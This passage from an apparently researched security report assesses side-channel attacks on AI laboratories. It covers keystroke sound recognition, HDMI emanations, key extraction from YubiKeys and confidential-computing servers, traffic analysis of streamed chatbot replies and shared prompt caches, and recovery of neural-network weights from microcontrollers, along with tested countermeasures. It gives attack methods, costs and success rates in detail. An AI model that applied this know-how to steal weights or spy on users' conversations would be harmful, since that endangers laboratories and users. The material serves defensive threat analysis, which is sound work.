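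Fernández and colleagues worked with whole screens, while earlier uses of deep learning for this purpose had tackled easier problems. They mention one study that only classified images from phone screens as one of the ten digits, and two that restored small patches of an HDMI picture containing a few characters.

Fernández and colleagues also reduced the number of real recordings they needed for training. The signal from an HDMI cable follows a published standard, unlike the sound of a key, so they could work out approximately what signal a given picture would produce. Of the roughly 3,500 examples in their dataset, about 1,300 are real captures and the rest are simulated. They report that training partly on simulations did not make the recovered pictures worse. An attacker who targets a video cable may therefore depend less on having a copy of the victim's equipment than one who targets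 a keyboard or a chip.

Fernández and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary laptop and commercially available radio equipment. In one scenario, the attacker works unnoticed on the other side of a wall and can adjust the antenna until the picture is clear. In the other, the attacker first gets into the room, hides a small antenna near the cable and leaves a computer to save images. The study covers monitors that use HDMI or the older DVI standard, but not HDMI 2.1, the newest version it discusses. It therefore does not show whether an attacker could read a laptop's built-in screen.

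### What an attacker could learn from a laboratory's staff

Both methods could help an attacker get closer to model weights, though neither recovers them. Both are also cheap to run. DECKER processed about 430 key presses per second on an ordinary laptop, which even the attackers in RAND's lowest classes could afford. Getting a microphone or antenna near the right person is harder. It is easiest in cafés, trains and homes, where a laboratory's building security offers no protection. Inside a guarded office, the most likely microphone is one an employee brought in, such as a phone infected with malware.

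A stolen password is much less useful if the laboratory also requires a hardware login key, a small device that proves its presence cryptographically at each login. The attacker then also needs the device, or a way to attack it, which the next section covers. Harrison and colleagues similarly expect two-factor login and fingerprint readers to make keyboard eavesdropping far less dangerous for passwords. Some passwords may still be useful, however, such as one that unlocks an encrypted laptop or a password manager, if a thief later gets hold of the machine.

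No login system protects what an employee types or reads after logging in, such as the research methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect. A description of a training method can be understood despite many misspellings, and a language model can correct an English explanation much more easily than a random password. An attack that gets one character in five wrong is therefore better suited to stealing research ideas than passwords.

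Source code is harder to recover from keystrokes than English prose. The studies of language-model correction used English sentences, and programmers don't type a program from beginning to end. They move around the file, delete lines, paste text and accept automatic completions, so even a perfect record of the keys would often be difficult to turn back into the finished code. A screen capture shows the code itself, but only the part visible at that moment.

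A microphone that can pick up typing can usually pick up speech too. Researchers discuss unpublished ideas aloud in meetings and on calls, and an eavesdropper can understand them without a neural network trained on keyboard sounds. For research secrets, recognizing keystrokes therefore adds only what people type but never say aloud. The threat to conversations is one reason secure areas ban microphones, a measure discussed in a later section.

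An attacker doesn't need a microphone to exploit leaks between a phone's apps, like those SCAgent found. These leaks could help the attacker choose whom to target, but they reveal far less than the text of a document.

### Countermeasures and their tested effect

Researchers have tested few defenses for keyboards, and most of the tests predate today's neural networks. Harrison and colleagues collect the main results. In a study by Halevi and Saxena, keystroke recognition fell from 64 to 40 percent when people touch-typed. Touch typing costs nothing, but many staff already do it, and 40 percent of the keys may still reveal part of an ordinary sentence.

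Anand and Saxena tried mixing other sounds into call audio. Fake keystrokes protected better than white noise, because software has become good at removing white noise. Harrison and colleagues consider fake keystrokes the most promising option for calls, provided that the software adds them only while someone is typing, so that the other participants don't hear constant clicking.

To counter an attack that identifies typed keys from their sound on a Skype call, Compagno, Conti and colleagues slightly distorted the audio whenever they detected a keystroke. The attack's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when it used one standard representation of sound, but fell only slightly when it used another. A laboratory should therefore not trust a defense tested against only one attack. Muting the microphone while typing is a simpler way to protect a call, but it doesn't stop a phone on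 the desk from recording the keystrokes.

Maurya suggests several measures without testing them, including keyboards that dampen the sound of typing, tighter limits on which programs can use the microphone, and adding noise during typing. Giving each keyboard a different sound would probably not stop DECKER, which Maurya designed to ignore such differences. Manufacturers would have to make the keys within each keyboard sound alike, which Maurya expects to be difficult without making the keyboard less pleasant to use. Maurya also recommends telling people about the risk, because most participants in the recordings did not know that anyone could recover their typing from its sound.

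Measures against sound don't protect a monitor cable, which instead needs the two that NSA described for teletypewriters, shielding the equipment and keeping outsiders at a distance.

Removing microphones from the room would protect both typing and conversation. Researchers in the 2000s advised people to check a room for microphones before typing anything private. Harrison and colleagues note that this would now mean removing phones, smartwatches, laptops, webcams and smart speakers. A laboratory can enforce this rule in a few rooms but would struggle to enforce it in its employees' homes.

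## The keys that protect the weights

A cryptographic key is a better target for a side-channel attack than the weights it protects, because it is much smaller. A trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times the size of a 256-bit key. If a side channel leaked one bit per second, an attacker would have the key in just over four minutes and the weights in about 250,000 years. Even at a million bits per second, extracting the weights would take about three months.

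An attacker can also fill in gaps in a key by trial and error. In a 2020 attack on a Bluetooth chip, the recordings did not fully determine the key, so the researchers had to try up to 2^23 (about 8.4 million) candidates. A computer can do this in seconds. The right key is easy to recognize because it decrypts the data into something readable.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to encrypted weights. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo noted that a laboratory's weights may be encrypted or kept in a protected device, and that a thief would have to get past such defenses. A thief needs no key if they find a forgotten, unencrypted copy on a researcher's laptop, or if they can read the memory of an accelerator that holds the decrypted weights.

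A company can also encrypt different parts of the file with different keys, so that one stolen key opens only one part. An attacker then has to steal more keys to get the whole file, but even a thousand keys total only 256,000 bits, about 31 million times smaller than the weights. Companies commonly encrypt such keys with a master key, which becomes the obvious target.

The key is useless without the encrypted file, so the thief still has to copy a terabyte over the network or carry off a disk. A laboratory can watch for transfers of that size or physically limit how fast data can leave, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, proposes. But an attacker can copy the encrypted file first and look for the key later. Even if the laboratory changes its key in the meantime, the old key still opens the stolen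 copy.

A hardware security module is a device built to hold keys. It encrypts and decrypts data internally and outputs only the results, so malware on the server can't copy the key, although it may be able to make the module decrypt data. A side-channel attack can still recover the key by measuring the module's timing, power draw or emissions, which the key affects whenever the module uses it. The attacker can then keep using the key after losing access to the module.

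Many keys, such as signing keys, prove the identity of a person or machine rather than decrypt files. A stolen signing key helps a thief only if another system then lets the thief in or sends them the secret. The attacks below recovered both signing keys and decryption keys, but none of those keys protected a model's weights.

### Login tokens and key-storage chips

Hardware login tokens store signing keys in a secure element, a small chip designed to keep its secrets even from an attacker who has the device. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered a secret key from a YubiKey 5Ci, which belongs to one of the most widespread families of these tokens, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions while it signed login requests. How long one step of the calculation took depended on secret numbers, and Roche used these timing differences, without a neural network, to recover the key.

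The flaw was in software from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels. A security certificate is therefore limited evidence that a chip never leaks its key.

The attacker needs the token for only a few minutes, whereas an earlier attack by Roche's company, NinjaLab, on Google's Titan token took about ten hours. Working out the key afterwards took Roche about a day, and he thinks a better program could do it in less than an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 but is confident that a cheaper one would have been enough.

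That puts the equipment roughly within the $10,000 budget of RAND's second-lowest class of attacker, OC2, but the research took much longer than the several weeks such an attacker has. Roche started in early 2022, gave up in the summer of 2023, and returned to the problem in early 2024. Someone repeating a published attack would need less time but still considerable skill.

An attacker needs only a few minutes of access to the token, but faces other obstacles to using the stolen key. Each account has its own key, and if the token is a second factor, the attacker also needs the account's password. The attacker must take the token, open its case and return it without the owner noticing, and Roche did not study how to repair the case convincingly. Tokens also count their logins, so a service that checks the count can detect two devices using the same key. On such a service, the clone would work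 only once after the attacker returns the token, and the service would lock the account at the owner's next login.

Yubico, which makes the tokens, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own when Roche contacted the company in April 2024. It released the new version in May, and Infineon had a working patch by July. YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware older than version 5.7 remain vulnerable. According to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, Yubico stressed in its advisory that an attacker would need physical access, detailed knowledge of the account and specialized equipment. Roche advises people to keep using even the affected tokens, because they protect against phishing, a far more common threat.

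The other products with the same flaw may matter more for model weights. Roche found the same leak in Infineon's TPMs, chips that help a computer check its software as it starts up. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module, with firmware older than 2.4.0. A company might keep its most important keys in such a module. However, the flaw exposes only keys for one type of signature, so an attacker could use it to impersonate a server or sign software, but not to take a file-encryption key from the module.

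### Reading keys from a distance

Roche had to measure in the near field, right beside the chip. Rambus' *TEMPEST side-channel attacks recover AES-256 encryption keys* describes how Craig Ramsay and Jasper Lohuis, of the security company Fox-IT, recovered 256-bit keys from farther away, in five minutes at one meter and 50 seconds at 30 centimeters. Their equipment cost less than €200 and fit in a jacket pocket, and they used classical statistics instead of a neural network.

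Side-channel attacks work from farthest away on chips that contain a radio transmitter, such as Bluetooth chips. The encryption circuits sit on the same piece of silicon as the transmitter, so traces of their activity can leak into the radio signal and travel with it. Wang, Wang and Dubrova (2020) describe the best-known deep-learning attack on these chips in *Far Field EM Side-Channel Attack on AES Using Deep Learning*. They trained neural networks on five Bluetooth devices, tested them on four others, and recovered an AES key from 15 meters away in an office.

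The table compares their results with the best earlier template attack at that distance. Averaging many recordings of the same encryption makes each trace clearer but requires the device to perform far more encryptions.

| Attack at 15 meters | Traces | Recordings averaged per trace | Total encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template attack, plus up to 8.4 million key guesses | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 million |
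| Neural network, with averaging | fewer than 400 | 1,000 | fewer than 400,000 |
| Neural network, without averaging | fewer than 10,000 | 1 | fewer than 10,000 |

The last row matters most in practice, because a real device rarely encrypts the same data a thousand times, and the earlier template attacks depended on such repetition.

Later studies attacked more realistic targets, with mixed results. *BlueScream*, a 2024 paper whose abstract mentions no neural network, tested an attack on widely used Bluetooth software. It reports recovering the full key when the researchers had modified the device's firmware, but only part of the key with the ordinary firmware.

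*The Weighted Sum Correlation Analysis* (Dubrova, Jendral and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the dedicated encryption circuit in a commercial Bluetooth chip. Its method, an improved form of classical correlation analysis, needed at most a third as many traces as other recent correlation methods and also outperformed deep learning. The same research group, including Dubrova, had shown the advantage of neural networks on these chips in the 2020 attack, on an easier target.

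These attacks matter for some staff devices but provide little evidence about the security of the keys to stored weights. Bluetooth keys protect wireless links, such as the one between a laptop and a headset. The attacks' long range depends on a transmitter on the same chip as the encryption circuit, and AI accelerators and server processors normally have no such transmitter.

### What confidential computing promises

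Confidential computing is meant to keep a server's owner from reading the weights even while the server runs the model. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and software that are running. A customer can check this statement before sending the server any secrets.

A developer could use these features to run a model in someone else's datacenter. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the developer would send the decryption key only to a machine with a valid attestation. But anyone who stole the key that signs attestations could make an unprotected machine look protected and receive the decryption key.

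In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that they could extract such a signing key from an Intel server with all its security updates installed. They put a small device between a memory module and its socket and observed the encrypted data passing through. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which confidential computing is meant to withstand. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version fits in a briefcase and that the attacker can remove it afterwards.

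These servers are vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data encrypted with the same key always looks the same. An observer who sees encrypted values repeat can learn about the data without breaking the cipher. This is a side channel, even though the attacker has to add hardware to observe it. Chuang and colleagues don't describe using a neural network, and one would add little because the repeated values match exactly and don't have to be picked out of noise.

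Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen key to sign false attestations for any machine. They also recovered signing keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from a malicious host, but it blocks only software, so a device attached to the memory can still read the encrypted data.

The attack on Nvidia's system was less direct. Goodin explains that Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to the particular virtual machine that uses the GPU, so the researchers could present a report from another computer as their own. They ran an unprotected language-model application that still passed Nvidia's check. They showed that a dishonest operator can persuade a customer to send secrets to an unprotected GPU, but not that anyone can read weights from the memory of a protected one. Nvidia's protection also relies on other companies'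 chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on confidential computing in the server's main processor.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked a copy of Secret Network, a blockchain that encrypts its users' data. This is the closest published parallel to stealing the key that protects a model's weights. All the computers that run the network share one master key. The researchers extracted a private key from one computer and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the network's confidential data, so they didn't have to read that data through the side channel.

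### Threat models that leave out physical attacks

Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which describe the attackers a product should withstand. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for this reason. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position on such attacks. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

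Intel's servers use weaker encryption partly because of cost. An earlier version of Intel's technology, for personal computers, used stronger encryption that doesn't produce the same output each time it encrypts the same data. That version had to protect only a few hundred megabytes of memory, while a server may have terabytes, and encrypting that much in the same way would slow the machine considerably. Intel told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. They expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

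Vendors sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access, and the company released updates in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about another physical attack, offers no fix. So a laboratory can't assume that a vendor will fix a physical weakness after researchers publish it.

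Customers may not know about the exclusion. Goodin found that Nvidia itself had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers." Anthropic had written in a post about keeping chat sessions confidential that the technology "includes protections against physical attacks." Goodin counted more than a dozen other organizations, beyond the examples in the article, whose statements were confusing, misleading or false. Some add protections of their own. Meta, for example, said WhatsApp has measures that would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD chips.

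The exclusion matters least when a laboratory runs its models in a building it controls, because guards and locked racks can keep outsiders away from the memory. Large cloud companies also have strong physical security, though Goodin notes that a government might be able to compel one to attack its own machines. The risk is greatest when another organization runs the model on its own premises, the last of RAND's five settings. The operator can open the server at any time, and the developer may not know where it is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement."

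Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or sending secrets only to individual processors known to be in one. Several blockchain services have begun to do this. A developer could apply the same rule to the keys for its weights, but the protection would then depend partly on the building's security.

Physical security alone would not stop every attack on confidential computing. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that needs no physical access and works every time. It gives a malicious cloud host full access to the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD servers and lets the host forge attestations.

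Machine learning has a small role in this area too. SNPeek, a toolkit for measuring what AMD's protected machines leak to a malicious host through software, uses statistics and machine learning to estimate the leakage automatically. In a document also called *SNPeek*, AMD classes all the techniques the researchers demonstrated as known, documented and out of scope.

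## Encrypted traffic and timing at inference servers

An inference server's traffic can reveal what users are discussing even if its encryption keys stay secret. Chatbots encrypt their answers before sending them, but anyone along the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can see the size and timing of each packet, both of which depend on the text.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending tokens as the model produces them so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. If each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper can work out the length of every token. "I have a rash", for example, might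 be sent as tokens of 1, 5, 2 and 5 characters, counting the spaces. Many other sentences fit that pattern, but in a long answer the lengths rule out most alternatives.

In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of responses and infer the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved AI tools on their computers. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding random-length filler to each token its AI services sent.

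### Whisper Leak

Other services grouped several tokens into each packet, which also hides the length of each token. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognize the topic of a conversation. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to most of the 28 commercial models they tested, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies.

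They then trained three classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on versions of the question absent from the training data. Two were neural networks: an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, and an adapted version of the language model BERT. The third, LightGBM, combines many decision trees. A neural network gave the best result for 23 of the 28 models and LightGBM for the other five, often by small margins. Packet sizes usually revealed much more than timing. For Mistral Large, the LSTM scored 100 percent with sizes alone and 64 percent with timing alone.

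These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision and lower recall. The curve plots precision against recall at every level of strictness, and a perfect classifier has an area of 100 percent. Random guessing scores about the same as the topic's share of the test data, which McDonald and Bar Or put at 50 percent.

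The paper reports that 17 models exceeded 98 percent, but its table shows 12 above that mark and 17 above 97 percent. The lowest score was 71 percent, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Grouping tokens gave only limited protection. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the best classifier still scored 83.5 percent against it.

### One conversation in 10,000

Almost half the conversations McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering, but on a real network hardly any would be. An eavesdropper watching a large population therefore needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of the target conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. With equal numbers of each, about 99 percent of its flags are correct. With 100 target conversations among a million others, it flags 90 of the targets and 10,000 unrelated conversations,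 so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. The table gives the projected precision for some of the models.

| Model | Best area under the curve | Precision when catching 5% of targets | When catching 20% | When catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
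| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision is 100% when the attack catches a fifth of the target conversations. For eight of those models, it is still 100% when the attack catches half. An eavesdropper willing to miss most target conversations could therefore trust that every conversation the attack flagged was a target.

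However, the test was too small to establish this. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce the figure of 10.5 percent. Perfect precision therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. If it caught a fifth of the targets in real traffic at these odds, about 98 percent of its flags would be wrong. Microsoft calls the precision figures projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

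The experiment also tested only one topic, with one question per conversation. Few of the random Quora questions used as background resemble a question about financial crime, which makes the target questions easier to pick out. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and McDonald and Bar Or expect that longer conversations would reveal more.

### What the providers changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random-length filler to each piece of a streamed answer, much as Cloudflare had done. All the results in the table predate these changes.

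The filler reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. For GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure service, the area under the curve fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Microsoft considers the remaining leak no longer a practical risk. This is plausible for mass surveillance, because the projected precision for models with similar scores fell sharply once the eavesdropper tried to catch more than 5 percent of the targets. It is less reassuring for someone the eavesdropper already suspects, because the topic then makes up a much larger share of the traffic.

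Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*NetEcho*, 2025) tried to recover whole conversations despite such defenses. They examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one. Their attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records the conversations and traffic. A language model then writes text that resembles the recorded conversations and fits the victim's packets. On medical and legal applications, this recovered an average of about 70 percent of the information in each conversation. But the researchers aimed for only 50 percent similarity in meaning, so a successful recovery may get the details wrong. The attack also requires examples of similar conversations.

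### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a common way of making large models faster, can make the speed of an answer depend on its content. A small model or another low-compute method drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and continues from there. Predictable text therefore comes out in bursts, faster than surprising text.

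Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, showed that an eavesdropper could use this difference. On open models with various speed-up methods, they distinguished medical-advice conversations from programming ones with 89.5 to 99.8 percent accuracy after several exchanges. Their simple statistical method did poorly on ChatGPT's website, so they trained a small convolutional network on packet sizes and timing. From a single message, the network distinguished medical from programming questions with 79 percent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 percent for GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50 percent. About half the time, it identified which of ten languages a story was in.

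Carlini and Nasr also tested how long a trained classifier stays useful. Over a month, their attack kept working on Claude models, slowly got worse on GPT-4, and suddenly dropped to the level of guessing on GPT-3.5, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An eavesdropper therefore has to keep collecting new examples, as an attacker on a chip does when the target device changes.

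Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, found that packet sizes reveal the bursts more reliably than timing does. They tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Across a distance of more than 1,500 miles, they identified the right question 77.6 percent of the time from packet sizes and 14.4 percent from timing, compared with 2 percent for guessing. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4 percent, while accuracy from packet sizes did not fall. Their best classifier, a random forest, is another method based on decision trees, and it beat a convolutional network.

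The results depend on how well the attacker knows the possible questions. In tests on three other kinds of speculative decoding, accuracy fell to 40 percent or less when users phrased the questions differently from the training examples. Randomness in the answers also matters. When the model was set to produce more varied text, the 77.6 percent accuracy fell to 24 percent.

Wei and colleagues also extracted stored text. One type of speculative decoding drafts tokens by looking them up in a collection of documents. A user who sees several tokens arrive together can infer that the phrase is in the collection. In three hours, Wei and colleagues obtained about 200,000 distinct sequences from a collection of 120,000 conversations. A provider can prevent this by looking up tokens only in public text.

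### Caches shared between users

Another customer of the same service may be able to learn about a prompt without seeing the victim's traffic. When a model processes a prompt, the server can save the intermediate results in a cache. If a later prompt starts with the same words, the server reuses those results and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, a fast first token in response to a guessed prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

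Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They detected caching in eight and found that seven of those shared a cache between all customers. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as limiting each cache to one organization. Gu and colleagues could check whether someone had sent a particular long prompt, but they could not extract an unknown one. Extraction is difficult because a single wrong token invalidates every later guess, and checking a guess adds it to the cache.

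Later attacks were more successful in the laboratory. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks on servers they controlled. One attack, which had to find a hidden token among 467 candidates, succeeded in 92.4 percent of cases on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4 percent with 8 billion and 6.2 percent with 1.8 billion. Yan and Zhang explain that the cache saves more time on larger models because they take longer to read a prompt. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size when testing a commercial service, so the pattern may not hold for every provider.

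Giving each customer a separate cache stopped nearly all the attacks, but the server then had to repeat work. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the typical wait for the first token rose by 44 to 46 percent. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. The slowdown therefore depends on how much of their prompts a service's customers have in common.

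Yan and Zhang's own defense, also called Mirage, keeps the shared cache but makes quick replies as slow as uncached ones when it detects customers trying many different continuations of the same sensitive text. On the 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request still took about 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. No attack succeeded in more than 0.4 percent of cases. The defense needs some way to tell which text is sensitive, and it does not hide token counts or packet sizes from an eavesdropper.

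### The price of hiding sizes and timing

Defenses against eavesdroppers send more data or slow the service. The table lists the defenses that researchers have measured. The attack results come from different tests, so they are comparable only within each row.

| Defense | Attack result before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random filler on Azure's GPT-4o mini (McDonald and Bar Or) | 97.5% → 92.9% area under the curve | not reported |
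| Groups of five tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.2% → 94.8% area under the curve | text appears in larger steps |
| Fake packets, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (McDonald and Bar Or) | 98.1% → 93.3% area under the curve | two to three times the traffic |
| Random filler, document lookup (Wei and colleagues) | 100% → 27% of questions identified | five to eight times the text data |
| Grouping 20 rounds of output, document lookup (Wei and colleagues) | 100% → 52% of questions identified | longer pauses between pieces of text |
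| Padding every packet to the same size (Wei and colleagues) | down to guessing, 2% | 230 times the text data |

These defenses worked less well for GPT-4o mini than for most other models that McDonald and Bar Or tried. For those models, grouping five or more tokens together removed most of the risk.

The overhead in the last row looks prohibitive because it is measured against very little data. A token is only a few characters long, and Wei and colleagues padded each packet to 1,024 bytes. An answer of 500 packets would come to about half a megabyte. One user would hardly notice the extra data, but a provider sending billions of answers would.

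Making packets equal in size does not hide their timing. Carlini and Nasr propose hiding it by sending packets at a constant rate and filling the gaps with empty ones. At one packet every 80 milliseconds, this adds less than 10 percent to the traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. At one every 10 milliseconds, the delay almost disappears, but traffic grows by 50 to 300 percent. These estimates date from 2024, and a faster model would need a higher rate.

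A service can also stop streaming and send the whole answer at once. That removes the pattern within the answer, but the answer's total length and the time it took still reveal some information. Users would also have to wait for the full answer, which could take a long time for a difficult question.

### Prompts and design, but not weights

None of these attacks recovers a model's weights. The weights affect packet sizes and timing mainly through the text the model writes, and a paying customer can read that text in full. An attacker attempting query-based extraction, which calculates weights from a model's answers, would learn more by buying access than by watching another customer's encrypted traffic.

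Timing can reveal something about a model's design. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into numbers for searching and comparison, reused cached results for prompts that began alike but ended differently. This is possible only if the model is decoder-only, meaning that it processes each token without using later ones. OpenAI had not published that the model was decoder-only. Attackers who try to recover a model's architecture from measurements at the chip look for much more than this one detail.

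An eavesdropper can also identify which model a service is running. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used a random forest to distinguish ten models by their encrypted traffic with about 96 percent accuracy, and 20 models with 92 percent. They could also separate two models with the same architecture but different training. But the classifier can only choose among models whose traffic it was trained on, so it can't identify a new one. The researchers tested only small models that they ran themselves.

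Identifying a model from its traffic also yields very little information compared with the trillions of bits in a large model's weights. Telling ten equally likely models apart takes 3.32 bits, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that the most revealing traffic feature supplies 3.02 of them.

### When the users are a laboratory's own staff

The risk to an AI company is greatest when its own researchers are the users. They may discuss unpublished methods with a model over the internet, and an eavesdropper might be able to infer part of the conversation. A researcher at a known company is also a more obvious target than a member of the public.

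A low base rate no longer protects users when a team often discusses the same subject. Suppose one in 20 of a team's conversations concerns a certain training method. The hypothetical classifier from earlier catches 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so about 83 percent of the conversations it flagged would be about the method. But the eavesdropper must already know about the method to train such a classifier. The flags could confirm that a laboratory is working on a known idea, and perhaps show when the work intensifies, but they would not reveal how the method works.

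AI agents, which carry out tasks through many calls to a model, also leave recognizable traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues used this traffic to identify a team of agents' task with about 85 percent accuracy, choosing among ten kinds that included research, coding and fixing bugs. Accuracy was 67 to 78 percent when they saw only one agent's traffic. It fell from 83 to 52 percent when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data. A rival would gain little from learning that an AI company's agents are writing code.

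A description of a new method would be worth far more, so attacks that reconstruct text are the more serious concern. Both NetEcho and the attack by Weiss and colleagues use a language model to guess the text that the traffic doesn't reveal. This works best for conventional answers. A new research idea is unlikely to resemble the attacker's examples, and a plausible guess at a number or a line of code can easily be wrong. None of these studies tested conversations about unpublished AI research, so it is unknown how much an eavesdropper could recover from such conversations.

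A company can reduce this risk more easily than a member of the public. It can run the model on its own network, where outsiders can't see the traffic, or turn off streaming for sensitive work. Microsoft recommends that people who have to use an outside service choose a provider that has introduced defenses, use a VPN (an encrypted connection through another server) and avoid discussing sensitive subjects on untrusted networks.

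## Recovering a model's design and weights from the chip

Someone who can measure a chip while it runs a model can learn much more about the model than someone who sees only its network traffic. Some published attacks of this kind recovered the model's architecture, some recovered the values of certain weights, and one produced a working copy that performed almost as well as the original. Researchers often call all three results "model extraction" or "model stealing". *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, calls its method a model extraction attack, although the method can't recover any weights. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the BarraCUDA attack reconstructed a model's parameters "with high accuracy", but it recovered fewer than 10,000 weights from a network with millions.

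A model's architecture takes far less information to specify than its weights. On one Google chip discussed below, each layer has one of 5,530 possible configurations, so specifying a layer takes about 12.4 bits. ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, has 75 layers on that chip, so fewer than 1,000 bits can describe them all, apart from the connections between them. The network's roughly 25 million weights, at 8 bits each, take up about 200 million bits.

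### A working copy from a microcontroller

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) obtained all three results, but from two microcontrollers, which are very small, simple processors of the kind found in wearables and surveillance cameras. They first removed the chips' packaging to show what a powerful attacker could measure. They expect the attack to work with the packaging in place, given better antennas, but did not test this.

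A microcontroller works through a network almost one multiplication at a time, so each neuron leaves its own pattern in the trace and a person can count the neurons by eye. Activation functions, the formulas that neurons apply to their totals, can be told apart by how long they take. Batina and colleagues recovered the weights with the correlation test described earlier, using emissions instead of power. Once they had the weights of one layer, they could calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and repeat the attack there. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They used no neural network to interpret the recordings, and the attacker only had to know the inputs.

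Their largest example was a network that classified handwritten digits, with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The recovered weights were off by an average of 0.0025, but the copy was right 98.15 percent of the time, compared with 98.16 percent for the original, so a thief doesn't need exact values to get a model that works. For a small network that sorts color photographs into ten categories, accuracy fell from 78.47 percent in the original to 78.11 percent in the copy.

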